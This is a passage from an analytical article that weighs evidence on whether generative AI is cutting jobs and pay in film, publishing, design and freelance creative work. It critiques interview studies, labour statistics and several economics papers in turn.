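- logging footage
- adapting music to a required length
- raising the resolution of an image

AI did worse where the work called for judgement or a particular style. No interviewee said AI had replaced an entire role, and Otis College concludes that it is replacing tasks rather than workers.

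Its own interviews include an exception. A video editor said, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore", and described being pointed towards AI tools instead. If the tools are why the position was cut, they have eliminated a job despite doing only some of the assistant's work. Some junior artists do only rotoscoping, so automating that one task could eliminate their jobs too.

AI didn't always save money. The owner of a visual effects company described a high-profile television production on which 15 artists fixed AI output, and the cost of their work wiped out the savings. Otis College argues that better models won't remove the need for such fixes, because a model produces what is common in its training data rather than what a particular project needs. That prediction is too confident, because the best AI agents have become far better at freelance projects since those interviews,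 as their scores on the Remote Labor Index show.

Creative firms use AI at about twice the national rate. Otis College cites Census Bureau figures showing that 46 percent of publishers, 43 percent of film and sound recording businesses and 41 percent of broadcasters use it. These figures don't measure how much of the work AI does, because a business counts as a user if it has used AI for any function in the past two weeks. Several production studios told interviewers that they used it mainly for office work such as e-mail and billing. One video game studio banned it because fans object to AI art.

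The interviews may understate AI's role. One video editor admitted hiding their use of AI for fear of looking expendable, and a study of working professionals is less likely to include people who have already left the industry. Otis College also trains artists, so it has an interest in saying that creative careers have a future. Its finding that workers face higher expectations and pressure to accept poorer work is more believable because it serves that interest less.

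### Screens and stages

Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment keeps growing. AI can generate songs and film clips but can't put on a concert. The contrast also makes a general fall in entertainment spending a less likely explanation, since that should have hurt theatres and stadiums too.

Recent figures only partly support the growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Performing Arts, Spectator Sports, and Related Industries* shows that jobs in performing arts and spectator sports rose from 604,400 in December 2025 to 619,400 in April 2026. But the bureau's figures for the wider arts, entertainment and recreation sector were flat at about 2.66 million jobs from July to September.

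The larger problem is that the same contrast could exist without AI. Politano himself describes how file-sharing and then streaming reduced the value of recorded music, and musicians came to depend on concerts and merchandise. That shift began around 2000. Social media creators can also draw viewers away from television without affecting demand for live shows.

Politano's case is stronger for some industries than for others. Newspapers and magazines have been shedding staff for decades, so their recent losses need no new explanation. Live broadcasting, streaming and graphic design had been fairly stable, so a sudden downturn there is stronger evidence of a new cause. But total employment has fallen by a steady 50,000 or so a year since 2022, while AI went from making clumsy still pictures to usable video. If AI were the main cause, losses should have accelerated sharply, though Politano does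 report some acceleration in recent months.

### Artists before and after ChatGPT

Comparing artists with each other avoids some of these problems, because film crews are no longer compared with hospital staff. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) compares more exposed artistic occupations with less exposed ones in the United States from 2017 to 2024, using a survey of employers and a large household survey. It estimates the gap between the two groups for each year instead of a single before-and-after average.

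Through 2023, he found little evidence that exposure had reduced artists' earnings. The estimates were close to zero, and slightly positive in some versions of the analysis. Employment in the more exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023 in some versions but not in others.

An effect that appears in some specifications but not others is weak evidence on whether AI has harmed artists. The exposure index covers language models, so it ranks artists mainly by how much of their work involves text. If image generators reduced work for illustrators but not for poets, the comparison could miss the effect or even show the opposite. Average earnings can also stay steady while employment falls, because people who lose their work are no longer counted in the average.

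Makridis also followed workers in a Gallup panel from 2023 to 2025 and found that artists used AI mostly for generating ideas and for supporting tasks. He interprets his results as an early reshuffling of tasks and does not rule out later harm.

### Industries that depend on copyright

*AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026), by three economists at the US Copyright Office, reports a clearer decline. It groups film and sound recording with publishing and with broadcasting and content providers. Payroll employment in these industries fell by 6.0 percent on average from the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2024, while in all other industries it rose by 3.9 percent.

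They then used a difference-in-differences test to estimate that each of the three industries had, in the average state, 1,432 fewer workers than it would otherwise have had. This number is harder to interpret than the percentages, because the method compares changes in the number of jobs, and some of the comparison industries are much larger. If an industry with 30,000 jobs grows by 4 percent, it gains 1,200 jobs. A publishing industry that stayed level at 10,000 jobs would look as if it had lost 1,200 by comparison. Part of the 1,432 may therefore reflect growth in other industries rather than job losses in creative ones.

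Palmedo and colleagues tested whether the two groups followed parallel trends before ChatGPT. The p-value was 0.089, so the groups pass at the usual 5 percent threshold but fail at the 10 percent threshold that the paper's tables also use. They warn that the pandemic may have distorted the comparison. Film payrolls, for example, grew by almost half between 2020 and 2022, so some of the later fall could be the end of an unusual rebound.

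The strikes seem to matter less to this result, since the estimates barely changed when the economists left out California and New York for the second and third quarters of 2023. But that exclusion doesn't cover the last weeks of the actors' strike, which ran into November, or any productions that never restarted.

The main part of the study compares metropolitan areas by how many information-sector job advertisements asked for AI skills, and relates this to creative employment. In film and sound recording, going from two such advertisements to three was associated with about 5.7 fewer jobs for workers aged 22 to 24 before 2023, and about 6.0 fewer afterwards. The association was almost as strong before ChatGPT existed, so most of it is probably due to something other than AI shutting young people out of film.

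Palmedo and colleagues say they haven't established that generative AI caused the decline. Their data also combine book publishers with software publishers and leave out freelancers.

### Commissions on freelance marketplaces

Online marketplaces show changes in demand more directly because they can record each commission and what the client paid. Researchers can see demand for articles or logos fall without waiting for anyone to lose a job. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied one such market and, according to Palmedo and colleagues' summary, found that freelancers in writing, design and related creative services lost both work and earnings after generative AI arrived.

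This is better evidence of displacement than a fall in film payrolls, because Hollywood strikes and streaming budgets don't affect whether a small business needs a logo or a product description. AI can produce either in minutes. The work is also the self-contained kind that AI agents have done best in tests.

Earnings per freelancer can fall even when clients buy as much work from people as before. If 100 designers share 1,000 commissions a month, they average ten each. If AI makes design easy enough for 25 more people to offer it, the average drops by a fifth, to eight, although clients still place every order with a person. Estimators therefore need the total number of commissions as well as the average.

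The result also covers only the short term, and it doesn't apply directly to film. Studios usually hire editors they already know, for months at a time, under contracts that may include union terms. A fall in logo commissions is a warning for freelance illustrators who work on pitch materials, but it can't be used to estimate the rate of job loss among people who edit feature films.

### Where an effect of AI is measurable

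AI's effect is clearest in freelance writing and design, because researchers can observe the commissions themselves. Among employees, the best evidence is about young people trying to enter exposed occupations across the whole economy, the group whose hiring has fallen most. The evidence is different for experienced writers on a payroll, as Otis College found that employment of writers had grown despite their high exposure scores.

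AI has had no clear effect on salaried artists' pay and possibly a small one on their employment, but the data stop before video generators became useful. Concept artists and storyboard artists may well have lost more, but the official figures don't count them separately.

Film and television have lost many jobs, but AI's share of the loss is unknown. Roughly half of the loss had happened by the end of 2023, and the strikes and streaming cuts explain that half much better than AI does. AI could have contributed more to the losses since 2024, most plausibly in post-production, where it already does tasks that junior staff used to do. Nobody has yet measured how many positions this has removed. AI has had no measurable effect so far on jobs for camera crews, make-up artists and others on set, and any jobs lost to generated scenes would be hard to distinguish from those lost because a series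 was cancelled or shot abroad.
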